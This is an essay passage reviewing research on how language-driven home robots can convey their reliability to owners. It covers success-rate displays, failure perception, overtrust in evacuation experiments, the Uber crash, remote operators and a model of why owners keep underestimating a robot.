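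Six people also noticed that similar requests produced different plans. One of the six succeeded in the first trial but failed in the other two with what seemed to be the same words. A menu avoids this problem because the same choice always gives the same command. With a text box, the system can save the plan that worked. SHRIMP keeps earlier plans so that users can return to them. A home robot could let its owner name a saved plan "after dinner" and run it again without using the language model.

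### Robo-Blocks: help with ideas the robot can't carry out

In *Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model helps users plan a robot program that they build themselves. With the model's help, the user first makes up a story about Misty, a small social robot. The model then turns the story into goals, such as greeting a visitor, with hints about which programming blocks to use. The user puts the blocks together, tries the program in a simulator and runs it on the robot.

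Fourteen beginners tried the system, and the study didn't compare it with any other. Eleven used the hints, and the average usability score was 73.9 out of 100. But four people got stuck on a task because a hint called for something the robot couldn't do. One wanted Misty to go off every hour and searched for a nonexistent timer block that the hint had mentioned.

This happened even though a description of Misty's abilities stayed on the screen while people wrote their stories and planned their goals, and the language model had also been given a description. Sato and colleagues therefore recommend mentioning the robot's limits each time the user introduces a new behaviour. The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and a current one would probably invent fewer blocks. A newer model wouldn't help with the stories people made up themselves, which also went beyond what Misty could do. One participant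 thought the most important thing to tell users was that the robot had no information about its surroundings. Telling them this would have ruled out many ideas.

### What language-driven robots could do in late 2026

Robots that take instructions in words are improving fast. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, announced on 10 November, as the company's most capable so far, with better dexterity, reliability and safety. An owner can't judge from such a general description how likely the robot is to manage a particular request.

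*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested general-purpose language models by giving them control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Artificial Analysis calls the test a research preview. Because it runs in simulation, its scores may overstate how well a real humanoid would perform, as simulated scores in RUIBench did for a real robot arm.

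Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks many such tests. By late November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in its index, ahead of every system designed for robots. Across five benchmarks, the best system reached a success rate of 80% or more on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Robots remained slow, and most of the tasks on real robots were still unsolved. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published by MIT, adds that language models take a long time between commands and may be less reliable than established robot software, which matters most where safety is at stake.

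The wording of a request still affects the result. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻 on a simulated contest, describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the request also included an instruction to grasp the handle, the model lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Few owners would think to add that instruction, because other adults already know how to hold a pot. The designer can test where the robot needs such advice and then add it to requests automatically.

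Fixed actions can limit a capable model. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports small-scale testing of GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time when it chose ready-made movements from written descriptions, and 90% of the time on a harder test when it worked from the camera images and controlled the movement itself, at about $5 per attempt. The real-arm results in RUIBench also suggest that fixed actions can limit a model. Both findings concern what the model should command, so they don't justify taking named actions away from the owner.

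### Open requests and visible actions

The best argument for a text box is that nobody can write a complete menu for a robot foundation model, because even experts guess wrong about what these models can learn. The roboticist in the *Scientific American* interview had set tasks such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, believing that a robot would need a sense of force to do them. A company then got robots to do them with cameras alone. A designer who shared that belief would have left both tasks off the menu, but an owner who could type a request might have found that they worked. A menu can also limit what people think to ask for. One Robo-Blocks participant called knowing the robot's limits a double-edged sword, because it is sometimes better to brainstorm without them.

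People have to think of a request before they can make it, and the evidence suggests this can be difficult. Voice assistants accepted many kinds of requests, but their owners settled on a few. People could ask the Furhat robot any science question, but some couldn't think of one. Letting owners make requests in their own words helps them discover hidden abilities, but a visible list probably makes more owners aware of the ordinary ones.

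A single success is also weak evidence of an ability. If the robot once holds a recipe card upright while its owner cooks, the owner knows that it can do this but not how reliably. A request such as "Put the mug in the cupboard" can have a test record, but a new request has none, so its chance of success has to be estimated another way.

Short sentences can also hide how much the owner is asking for. Suppose three mugs and two glasses are on the table. At 90% for each mug and 60% for each glass, the home robot has a

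$$0.9^3 \times 0.6^2 \approx 0.26$$

or 26% chance of picking up all five without a failed grasp. "Clear the table" sounds like one job. A plan that lists five objects, with the glasses marked as the risky ones, gives the owner a chance to put those away by hand.

The designer of the home robot should therefore offer both a menu and a text box. The menu can stay on the screen under the text box, along with a few example requests from tests. When a typed request matches an action, the screen shows the same one-line summary of settings as it does after a menu choice, and the owner can correct it. This line should be enough for simple requests, since showing the full plan made SHRIMP's easiest job more demanding.

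If a request matches nothing on the menu but a failure would be harmless, as with the recipe card, the robot can label the attempt as untested and try it slowly. If owners often ask for the same thing, the manufacturer can test it and add it to the menu. If someone asks the robot to put the milk in the mug, it could spill a litre, so it should refuse and offer something it can do: "This robot can't pour. It can stand the carton next to the mug."

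## Telling users how reliable an action is

The home robot picks up mugs 90% of the time, but its owner selects "put away", and that name covers three steps. Suppose the robot finds and reaches the mug in 95% of tries, picks it up in 90%, and gets it into the cupboard in 95%. If the steps fail independently, the whole action succeeds in

$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 \approx 0.81$$

or 81% of cases. No single step looks bad, yet almost one mug in five never reaches the cupboard.

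After a dinner party, the owner may want ten mugs put away. The probability that the robot puts away all ten is $0.81^{10}$, or about 12%. Raising the success rate of the grasp alone from 90% to 99% would increase that to only about 32%. The robot would need to succeed at about 99% of its "put away" actions, and about 99.6% of its individual steps, to put away all ten mugs on nine evenings out of ten.

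These figures hold only if failures are independent. If a cupboard door sticks on damp days, failures will cluster on those days, and more than 12% of evenings will pass without a failure. A designer who wants to quote a figure for ten mugs should therefore test runs of ten mugs.

Users also can't tell from the 81% success rate what goes wrong. In 100 attempts, the robot fails to reach the mug about 5 times, fails to grasp it 9 or 10 times, and drops it on the way into the cupboard about 4 times. Failing to reach the mug wastes a minute, but a dropped mug may break on the floor.

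### What people do with a success rate

Owners of robots that run on foundation models will often request tasks that nobody has tested. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied what information helps people judge such requests. They collected 16 kitchen tasks from three published evaluations of robot-learning systems, with videos and success rates from real robots. The rates ranged from 20% for pushing down a toaster lever to 100% for wiping a cutting board, and averaged about 66%.

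The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who didn't finish or kept failing checks on whether they had read the information. Before each task, participants saw a picture of the robot and up to four kinds of information:

- the robot's estimate of its success rate
- the robot's estimate of how it might fail
- its past success rate on a similar task
- a past failure on a similar task

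Each participant saw all 16 combinations, from none to all four, each with a different task. They rated their confidence in the robot, then watched a video of it succeeding or failing. The researchers chose between the two videos at random, in proportion to the task's real success rate. They had no working estimator, so they presented real results as estimates. These were probably better than the estimates a robot could give today.

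All four kinds of information made people feel better informed, but only the estimated success rate significantly improved their predictions, which were correct 61.9% of the time when people were given that rate. Higher success rates also made people more comfortable with the robot doing the task in their home, while descriptions of failures did not.

That score looks poor, because always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time, and predicting success only when the rate was above 50% would have been right about 76% of the time.

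The comparison is partly unfair because participants rated their agreement with the statement "I am confident the robot will be able to successfully perform this task" instead of giving a yes-or-no prediction. The researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as predicting success, and everything else, including "neutral", as predicting failure. A cautious person who understood every rate perfectly but agreed only at 80% or above would score about 67%, because the tasks with rates of 60% to 75% would mostly count against them. It is therefore unclear whether the 61.9% reflects caution or confusion.

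Always predicting success is also useless for deciding what to delegate. A user who relied on that prediction would have the robot put the bottle of tea in the refrigerator door, which it managed in only one of five tries.

When participants expressed the highest confidence in the robot, its estimated success rate averaged only about 76%, which is further evidence that people were too optimistic. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of poor calibration, a mismatch between trust and performance. Five participants described using a threshold, and one of them thought anything below 70% was "iffy".

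Most of the rates came from five attempts. Four successes in five is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 38% to 96%. This uncertainty didn't affect the predictions in the study, because the researchers chose the videos using the recorded rates. An owner deciding whether to hand the robot a vase should see the number of attempts as well as the percentage.

### When a similar task is a bad guide

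Participants valued the past success rate on a similar task at least as much as the robot's estimate. In the final questionnaire, 84% called the past rate useful for deciding whether to use the robot, compared with 79% for the estimated rate, 71% for past failures and 63% for estimated failures. One participant called real data "tangible evidence" of reliability. But this information did not significantly improve predictions.

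The pairs of tasks listed in the paper's appendix suggest why. Three members of the laboratory matched the tasks by the skills they seemed to require. They paired putting away a bottle of tea with putting away a can of soup, but the robot succeeded with the bottle 20% of the time and with the can 80%. They also paired wiping a board (100%) with pushing down the toaster lever (20%). Across all 16 tasks, the "similar" task's success rate differed from the actual task's rate by an average of 30 percentage points. Someone who predicted success whenever the similar task's rate was above 50% would have been right only about 49% of the time.

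Some of the paired tasks also came from different robots running different software, so a manufacturer with a long record of tests on one robot could probably do better, although the same system handled both the soup and the tea. Nineteen participants sensibly said that the value of past data depended on how similar the tasks were, but tasks that seem similar to a person may not be similar for a robot. The home robot should not quote its 90% for mugs when asked to pick up a jam jar, unless tests have shown that its results with mugs predict its results with jam jars.

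Descriptions of failures are more useful than their effect on prediction scores would suggest. They tell users what they could lose if the robot fails, even though they don't tell them whether it will fail this time. In the study, robots succeeded in four of five tries at moving a banana from the stove to the sink, and in four of five at moving a pot the same way. When the banana task failed, nothing reached the sink. When the pot task failed, the robot pushed the pot around on the stove and towards the edge. Only the pot task needs somebody standing nearby, although both have the same success rate.

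Sheidlower and colleagues also asked 14 people in a university lobby to watch a real arm put cans of soup on a shelf. The arm sometimes missed a can, dropped one or pushed one into the shelf. Again, most people called all four kinds of information useful, with no significant differences between them. Being near the robot seemed to make failures feel more personal. One person worried about a can landing on their ceramic tile floor, and others asked how much space the robot would need and how quickly it worked, none of which a success rate covers.

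### What people learn by watching a robot fail

Owners will also judge reliability from what they see the robot do. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, used bets to measure how different failures affect this judgement. They told 326 people online that a robot arm would put a plastic water bottle in the trash. Before each of three videos, participants bet $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The rating was made negative if they bet on the coin, so scores ran from −5 to +5.

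The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success. The table gives the average change in score after that video:

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle with a closed gripper | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Reached for the bottle and froze for 15 seconds | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
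| Put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A plain success raised the score by 1.31. With about 30 people per video, the exact order of the failures is uncertain, and the overall difference between them is not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.068). The gap between the closed gripper and the thermos is still large, at about three standard errors.

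Of the people who saw only the thermos failure, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, although the water bottle was still on the table. In a home, throwing away somebody's thermos is worse than failing to pick up an empty bottle, but it did not lower people's opinion of the robot. One participant who saw the stapler video reasoned that the robot seemed capable but might not pick the right item. That is a fair judgment of its grip, but an owner who reasons this way may stop checking which object the robot takes. A reliability record should count wrong-object errors separately, because people watching the robot may overlook them.

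How bad a failure seems depends on what researchers ask. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), participants ranked a robot's failures by severity, and the researchers then grouped planning and grasping failures as severe and freezing as mild. In the betting study, however, freezing was the second most damaging failure. Both results make sense, because a frozen robot breaks nothing but also gives people little reason to bet on it.

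People forgave failures quickly. After two more videos, both showing successes, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. Those who had first seen only a failure averaged 3.88, compared with 4.58 for everyone else. Violette and colleagues conclude that success can restore a robot's reputation without an apology or explanation.

That helps the robot's reputation but not the accuracy of people's beliefs. Those participants had seen the robot succeed in two of three attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 21% to 94%. They had reason to bet on the robot instead of a coin, but not to be highly confident in it. The home robot picks up glasses 60% of the time, so it will succeed twice in a row in 36% of pairs of attempts. An owner who relaxes after seeing two successes has learned very little about how reliably it picks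 up glasses.

Trust can recover even while the robot keeps failing. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) describes an experiment with a robot that helps people bathe. Ratings of its reliability and competence fell when it first made deliberate errors, then returned almost to their starting level as the errors continued. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that people may not have found the errors serious. The ratings recovered although the robot had not become more reliable, so the home robot should keep a count of its attempts instead of relying on its owner's memory.

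### A sentence before the attempt

Text is the simplest way to pass such a record on. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested a single sentence of text with 155 people online. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could drive the robot themselves, let it drive or abort the run. They lost all five of the run's bonus points if the robot fell into a crater, three if they aborted, and a tenth of a point for each step they drove manually.

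In some runs, participants first read a message such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal." To produce an accurate message, the robot simulated the run 100 times, compared the good outcomes with the bad ones, and chose one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Other participants received labels chosen at random.

People had significantly fewer failed runs when they received accurate messages than when they had no message. They also aborted more runs, so some of the improvement came from giving up in time, which is a proper use of a warning. The messages hardly changed people's stated trust in the robot, while better driving raised it a great deal. A designer who measured only trust might have concluded that the messages had no effect.

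Conlon and colleagues left the random messages out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from accuracy. Any message might have made people more careful. The labels would also need to be clearer for home use. "Fair" meant an even chance of meeting or missing the user's requirements. Participants had read definitions and taken a quiz, but an owner who hadn't might think "fair confidence" was good enough for handling a wine glass. A label such as "Worked in 27 of 50 tests" is harder to misread.

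*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) summarises related experiments in which people approved or cancelled a robot's delivery runs. Participants in one group reported slightly more trust in the robot, and the paper interprets the small increase as a sign of reasonable calibration. That reading is generous, because trust could also have risen only slightly if people had mostly ignored the reports. To show calibration, researchers would need to compare trust with performance on easy and difficult runs.

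A robot can also explain a failure after it happens. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) describes two online studies with 600 people in total. Participants watched a two-minute video of a robot working in a restaurant, either flawlessly or with errors such as misunderstanding a customer and shutting down halfway through. The first study confirmed that these videos raised or lowered expectations. In the second, participants then watched the robot fail at a new task, and half of them heard it explain why.

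Explanations improved people's opinion of Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, especially when people started with low expectations. They made little difference for Pepper, a humanoid with arms and a fixed face. People were more satisfied with Furhat and found it more expressive, but these results don't show whether anyone got better at predicting the next failure. For the home robot, an explanation such as "the glass was wet" is useful if it leads the owner to dry the next glass.

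### Motion that shows an inability

A robot can also show that it cannot do something. Suppose the home robot tries to lift a jug that is too heavy. If it stops with its hand on the handle, the owner may think it has crashed or is waiting for permission. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way for the arm to act out the attempt.

The hand is stuck at a position $x_f$ and should have moved to $x_d$. The method keeps the hand where it is and moves the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction that the hand would have gone. It chooses the movement $\xi$ that minimises

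$$\sum_{b} d\big(\phi_b(\xi_T) - \phi_b(\xi_0),\; x_d - x_f\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{t}\lVert \xi_{t+1} - \xi_t \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_b$ gives the position of body part $b$, and $\xi_0$ and $\xi_T$ are the arm's postures at the start and end of the attempt. The second sum penalises jerky movement, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters. The function $d$ compares the movement of each body part, $v_1$, with the movement the hand should have made, $v_2$:

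$$d(v_1, v_2) = -\lVert v_1 \rVert\,\lVert v_2 \rVert \cos^k\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. This is lowest when the body part moves a long way in the right direction, and a larger $k$ gives more weight to the direction. With the jug, the elbow rises while the hand stays on the handle. Copying the joint angles of a successful lift worked badly in simulation because it made the elbow go down.

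Two preliminary studies, with 60 people each, determined the details of the motion. People preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and found three repetitions clearer than one. In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the new motion, and the other half saw the robot repeatedly reach the point of failure and back away.

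With the new motion, 95% of people ranked the correct goal first among four, compared with 60% when the robot repeated the failure. The largest gains were for pushing a shelf, because a hand resting on a shelf could be doing several things, whereas it was already fairly clear what a hand closing on a cup was doing. People also ranked the true cause of the failure second on average among five options, up from third. That is a decent result, because another option, that the robot wasn't strong enough, was also reasonable.

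Participants then compared both kinds of motion and rated the robot with the new motion as more trustworthy and a better teammate, even though it had failed at the same task. They may have rated it higher because they could understand it, but designers should check that the new motion doesn't make people expect more successful lifts.

The method can show that the jug won't move, but not that a glass slips in two of five attempts. Kwon and colleagues state that it doesn't cover failures of grasping or perception, which account for most of the home robot's trouble with glasses. It also works only once the attempt has begun. It suits limits that the robot discovers by touch, such as an unknown weight or a locked door. The robot needs text to explain other limits.

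### Descriptions, videos and first sessions

People form expectations of a robot before they see any messages about its reliability, so a manufacturer might try to lower those expectations. In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) set high or low expectations for 24 people before they interacted with a robot pet, either the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. Those with lower expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot as more competent.

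The groups were small, with only 24 people and two robots in the study. The higher competence rating is also hard to count as a success, because both groups had the same robots. People may have rated the robots against what they had been told to expect, in which case a modest description pleasantly surprises them without giving them accurate beliefs. It could even do harm if it keeps people from using a robot for tasks it does well. An owner who reads that the home robot "can sometimes move light objects" may never let it move mugs, which it handles well. An accurate description would say that it is good with mugs and poor with glasses.

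Companies make promotional videos to impress, so it is harder to keep these videos from overstating what a robot can do. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures*, Nakajima (2026) tested whether labels help. The experiment had 9,341 participants in Brazil, China, France, India, South Korea and the United States, with samples matched to each country's population by age, gender and education. Everyone watched robot videos, some computer-generated and some showing a robot that a person controlled remotely. Half the participants also saw text that disclosed these facts and pointed out visible signs of them.

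| What people judged | Correct without disclosures | Gain with disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the video was real or computer-generated | 62.0% | 4.7 points |
| Whether a person controlled the robot remotely | 52.4% | 2.9 points |
| Whether the robot could do the task outside a laboratory | 46.1% | 1.5 points |
| Which tasks the robot could do | 27.9% | 1.2 points |

All four gains are statistically significant but tiny. Beliefs about capability improved because fewer people overestimated the robot. Many people evidently still got the answer wrong when it was on the screen, perhaps because they didn't read the text or didn't believe it. In later videos without labels, people who had seen the disclosures remained about three points better at recognising computer-generated footage and remote control, but their advantage in judging capability was no longer distinguishable from zero.

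Nakajima argues that every video needs a label and proposes a permanent tag in the corner or a statement in the first line of the description. The labels take almost no effort to add, so even a gain of one point may justify them. But the labels tested left out the information most relevant to capability. Someone who learns that nobody was steering the robot still doesn't know how many attempts the company filmed. A label such as "Attempt 7 of 9; the other eight failed" would be a more direct correction, but this experiment didn't test such a label.

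First-hand experience might teach users more than a label. Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which new owners encounter the robot's limits in guided sessions before they use it alone. They point out that drivers of partly automated cars mostly discover the car's limits by watching it fail during the first few drives. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and one difficulty is that an owner may see no failures during the sessions. If the home robot demonstrates three grasps of a glass, there is a 22% chance that all three succeed. With ten grasps of a mug, the chance that all succeed is 35%.

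A short session should therefore include failures deliberately. The robot could make a few attempts with plastic tumblers and then show sped-up recordings of 20 earlier attempts, 12 successful and 8 not. This would also satisfy the eight participants in the success-rate study who wanted to watch the robot try a task repeatedly. Violette and colleagues note that people give too much weight to a robot's most recent performance, so a session that ends with two successes may lead users to overestimate its reliability. Mixing the successful and failed recordings and finishing with the total would help.

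### Can information overcome a humanlike appearance?

Malle and colleagues call it "questionable (though empirically testable)" whether explicit information can ever correct a user's mistaken mental model of a robot. They expect people to ignore manuals, and they think that information may fail even when it is given during a purchase, a training session or a first meeting. They doubt it will work because eyes, speech and self-propelled movement prompt people to see a mind in a machine whenever it is present.

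They cite an experiment in which people took the visual perspective of a very humanlike robot even after being told that it was a wax figure. In another, children who had been shown the mechanical side of robots treated them just as socially as other children did. Both are good evidence that knowledge doesn't stop social reactions, but weaker evidence about reliability, because someone can see the room from a robot's point of view and still believe that it drops glasses.

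The experiments with success rates and warnings suggest that specific information works when people see it just before a decision. A higher success rate made people more willing to let the robot do the task, and a one-sentence warning about the next run changed how they drove. But the robots were mechanical arms and a figure on a grid, with hardly any of the cues that worry Malle and colleagues, so the experiments don't refute the doubt about humanlike robots.

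The comparison of Furhat and Pepper comes closer to testing the idea that a human appearance overpowers information, but its results are mixed. Explanations helped Furhat more than Pepper, even though Furhat has the more lifelike face. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because the two robots had different jobs in the restaurant and the researchers measured opinions of the robots instead of beliefs about what they could do.

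The video experiment supports the doubt about lasting beliefs, since the small improvement in judgements of capability faded once the labels were gone. So does Singer and Jenness's experiment with a car they called "AutonoDrive", in which a confident name and a lively video seem to have weakened the effect of an explicit statement of what the car couldn't do. A car has no eyes or voice, so this can apparently happen without a human appearance.

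The doubt is therefore well founded for general statements that people read once, but unproven for specific ones that appear with each command. Malle and colleagues also recommend leaving out features that suggest abilities the robot lacks, and adding new features in small steps. They warn that having a robot talk about its own limits can backfire, because users may suspect a fault or think the robot is wise. This is a reason to show the home robot's record on the screen instead of having the robot recite it. Before the robot moves a glass, the command line could add: "Reached the cupboard in 27 of 50 tests. Usual failure: the glass slips as the robot lifts it."

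An experiment could test whether that line still works when the robot has a friendly face. Researchers would build two versions of the home robot, one with eyes and a voice and one without, and show the line to half of the people who meet each version. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 50 glasses the robot will get into the cupboard. If Malle and colleagues are right, the line will bring estimates close to 27 for the plain robot but leave them too high for the one with a face. Researchers could remove the line for some owners and ask again a month later to see whether those owners had learned the number or had only been reading it.

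## What happens when users expect too much or too little

A wrong belief about a robot does harm only when it changes what somebody does. Ana overestimates the home robot's success rate with glasses by 20 percentage points. As a result, she lets it put away a tumbler, which she would do herself if she knew the true rate. The same error does no harm with the heirloom glass, because she puts that away herself either way.

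### Obeying a robot that has made mistakes

People may keep relying on a robot after seeing it fail, so overestimation may not correct itself. Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* with a home companion robot that either worked properly or made mistakes. The robot then asked people to do unusual things, such as pour orange juice into a potted plant. People who had seen the faulty version rated it less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. People's willingness depended more on the request itself, and they were more reluctant when they couldn't undo the result.

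These participants had noticed the faults and lowered their opinion of the robot, so their beliefs about it were not the problem. They may have obeyed out of politeness or because they were in an experiment, and it wasn't their plant. Serena Booth, then a student, found a similar gap between belief and behaviour in 72 trials with a knee-high robot that asked people to let it into a student residence. According to Robohub's *In automation we trust*, she had expected people who thought the robot was dangerous to keep it out. But interviews afterwards showed that those who had felt threatened were just as likely to have helped it get in.

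*Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, a student project by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, tried to replicate the faulty-robot experiment. A remotely controlled robot fetched soap, water and an apple, then pointed to where each belonged. The faulty version pointed to the fridge for the soap. Trust did not differ significantly between people who saw the correct, partly faulty and fully faulty versions (p = 0.101). But nearly all the reported averages are whole numbers or thirds, which suggests about three people per group, far too few to confirm or contradict the original result. Participants did hesitate before throwing away a full bottle of dish soap, and often looked to the researchers for confirmation, which an owner alone at home could not do.

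### The staged fire

Georgia Tech's 2016 paper *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. With several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down. While the volunteers sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the way they had come in.

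*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including 13 who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. For those 13, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of following goes down only to about 75%, so the result is strong even for such a small group. The other volunteers, who took part in smaller trials of different failures, questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

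It is less clear what the volunteers believed. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure under time pressure. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, they also considered that people may have sensed there was no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. A later study at the University of Toronto counts somewhat against the authority explanation, although its participants did not have to escape from smoke. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the 32 participants were more likely to accept help from a Pepper robot when the researchers presented it as an assistant than when it was in charge.

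Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, define overtrust as underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, the chance that its advice is wrong, or both. Following the robot therefore isn't enough to show overtrust, because people may follow it for other reasons. The researchers designed a virtual reality experiment to rule out some of these reasons. Participants first explore a building freely and learn that they can use any exit. The robot then makes two navigation errors before an attack begins. In one version, the robot switches itself off when the attack begins, which shows what people do without its advice.

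A 2019 virtual experiment produced very different figures from the staged fire. Alan Wagner, who worked on both, reports them in a 2021 review, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Remote participants saw either one robot that led them all the way to an exit or several robots that stood still and pointed.

| What people had seen | Followed a leading robot | Followed pointing robots |
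|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| An earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| A crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Both | under 12% | 3% |

The robot in the smoky hallway stood and pointed, so the 19% in the right-hand column is the closest match to the people who had watched it get lost. In the real building, everyone followed the robot. Smoke, or being in a building with researchers, may make people more obedient. Wagner says physical experiments meant to check the group's simulations had "mixed results".

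*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a preregistered study that repeated an earlier physical evacuation experiment in virtual reality. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot all closely matched the original results. This supports using virtual reality for such experiments, but it doesn't show how many people would follow a robot in a real fire. In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) describe new physical trials with nearly 70 people so far and plan a version in which actors ignore the robot. That version should show whether a crowd that ignores the robot also influences evacuees in a real building.

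The 2016 result, in which every participant obeyed the robot, is therefore a poor estimate of how people generally behave. Leichtmann, Nitsch and Mara warn in *Crisis Ahead?* that user studies of robots may often fail to replicate, and the 2016 study was small. Still, in both evacuation experiments, many people followed a robot soon after watching it fail. The home robot's designer shouldn't assume that an owner who has seen one glass slip will withhold the next one.

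### A safety driver who stopped watching

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

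The Board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The Board also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did, and it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

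The crash doesn't show how likely the operator thought the car was to fail. She may have trusted it too much, or she may just have been bored. Uber's mistake is easier to identify. It expected one person to stay alert for hours when there was usually nothing to do.

A home robot's maker would make the same mistake by writing "supervise the robot at all times" in the manual and counting that as protection. Supervision also gets harder as the robot improves. An owner will keep watching a robot that drops four glasses in ten. But a robot that moves ten objects a day and fails once in 1,000 attempts will fail about once every 100 days on average, and its owner probably won't be watching when it does. The robot therefore needs protection that works even when the owner isn't watching, such as carrying glasses low over a soft mat.

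### Robots with remote operators

Some home robots rely on people the owner never sees. When the company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered remote operators who could guide the robot through chores it hadn't learned. An owner who comes home to folded laundry may not know whether the robot folded it on its own or an operator guided it.

People can't reliably tell by watching whether a robot is autonomous or remotely operated. In the six-country experiment on robot videos, Nakajima found that people who saw no labels correctly identified 64.7% of the videos with a remote operator, but only 44.6% of those without one. If everyone who was wrong gave the opposite answer, people thought they saw remote control in about 55% of the videos without it, compared with 65% of those with it. So they sometimes credited a robot with its operator's skill, and more often attributed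 an autonomous robot's skill to an operator. These people judged short clips from one research institute, so owners who live with a robot may do better.

Suppose a remote operator takes over whenever a home robot has to move a glass, and succeeds 95% of the time. After watching this for a month, the owner will reasonably expect the same success rate in future. If the owner then turns off remote access because guests are staying, the rate falls to 60%, although the robot and its menu look the same. The maker should keep separate records for the robot and the operator, and the screen should show which of them is in control before the arm moves.

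### Why underestimation lasts

An owner who expects too much gives the robot jobs and sees some of them go wrong, but one who expects too little doesn't give it those jobs, so nothing happens to change their mind.

Even a reasonable owner can get stuck this way. Suppose Dina, a new owner, starts out thinking that the home robot is as likely to fail with a mug as to succeed. She isn't sure about this, and gives it only as much weight as if she had seen one success and one failure. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures of her own, her estimate is

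$$\hat{p} = \frac{1+s}{2+s+f}$$

For Dina, a broken mug is twice as bad as putting a mug away by hand, so she uses the robot as long as she estimates its chance of success to be at least 50%. This means she stops as soon as the failures outnumber the successes. If the first attempt fails, her estimate falls to 33% and she never uses the robot again.

Let $x$ be the chance that she eventually stops. Either the first attempt fails, or it succeeds and the failures later catch up by one and then by one more. With a true success rate of $p$, this gives

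$$x = (1-p) + p\,x^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

when $p$ is above one half. For mugs, $x$ is $0.1/0.9$, or about 11%. One in nine owners like Dina will give up on a robot that handles 90% of mugs, and each of them will go on believing that it fails more often than it succeeds. With cheap tumblers that matter to her as little as the mugs, the robot would still be worth using at its true rate of 60%, but two in three owners would give up.

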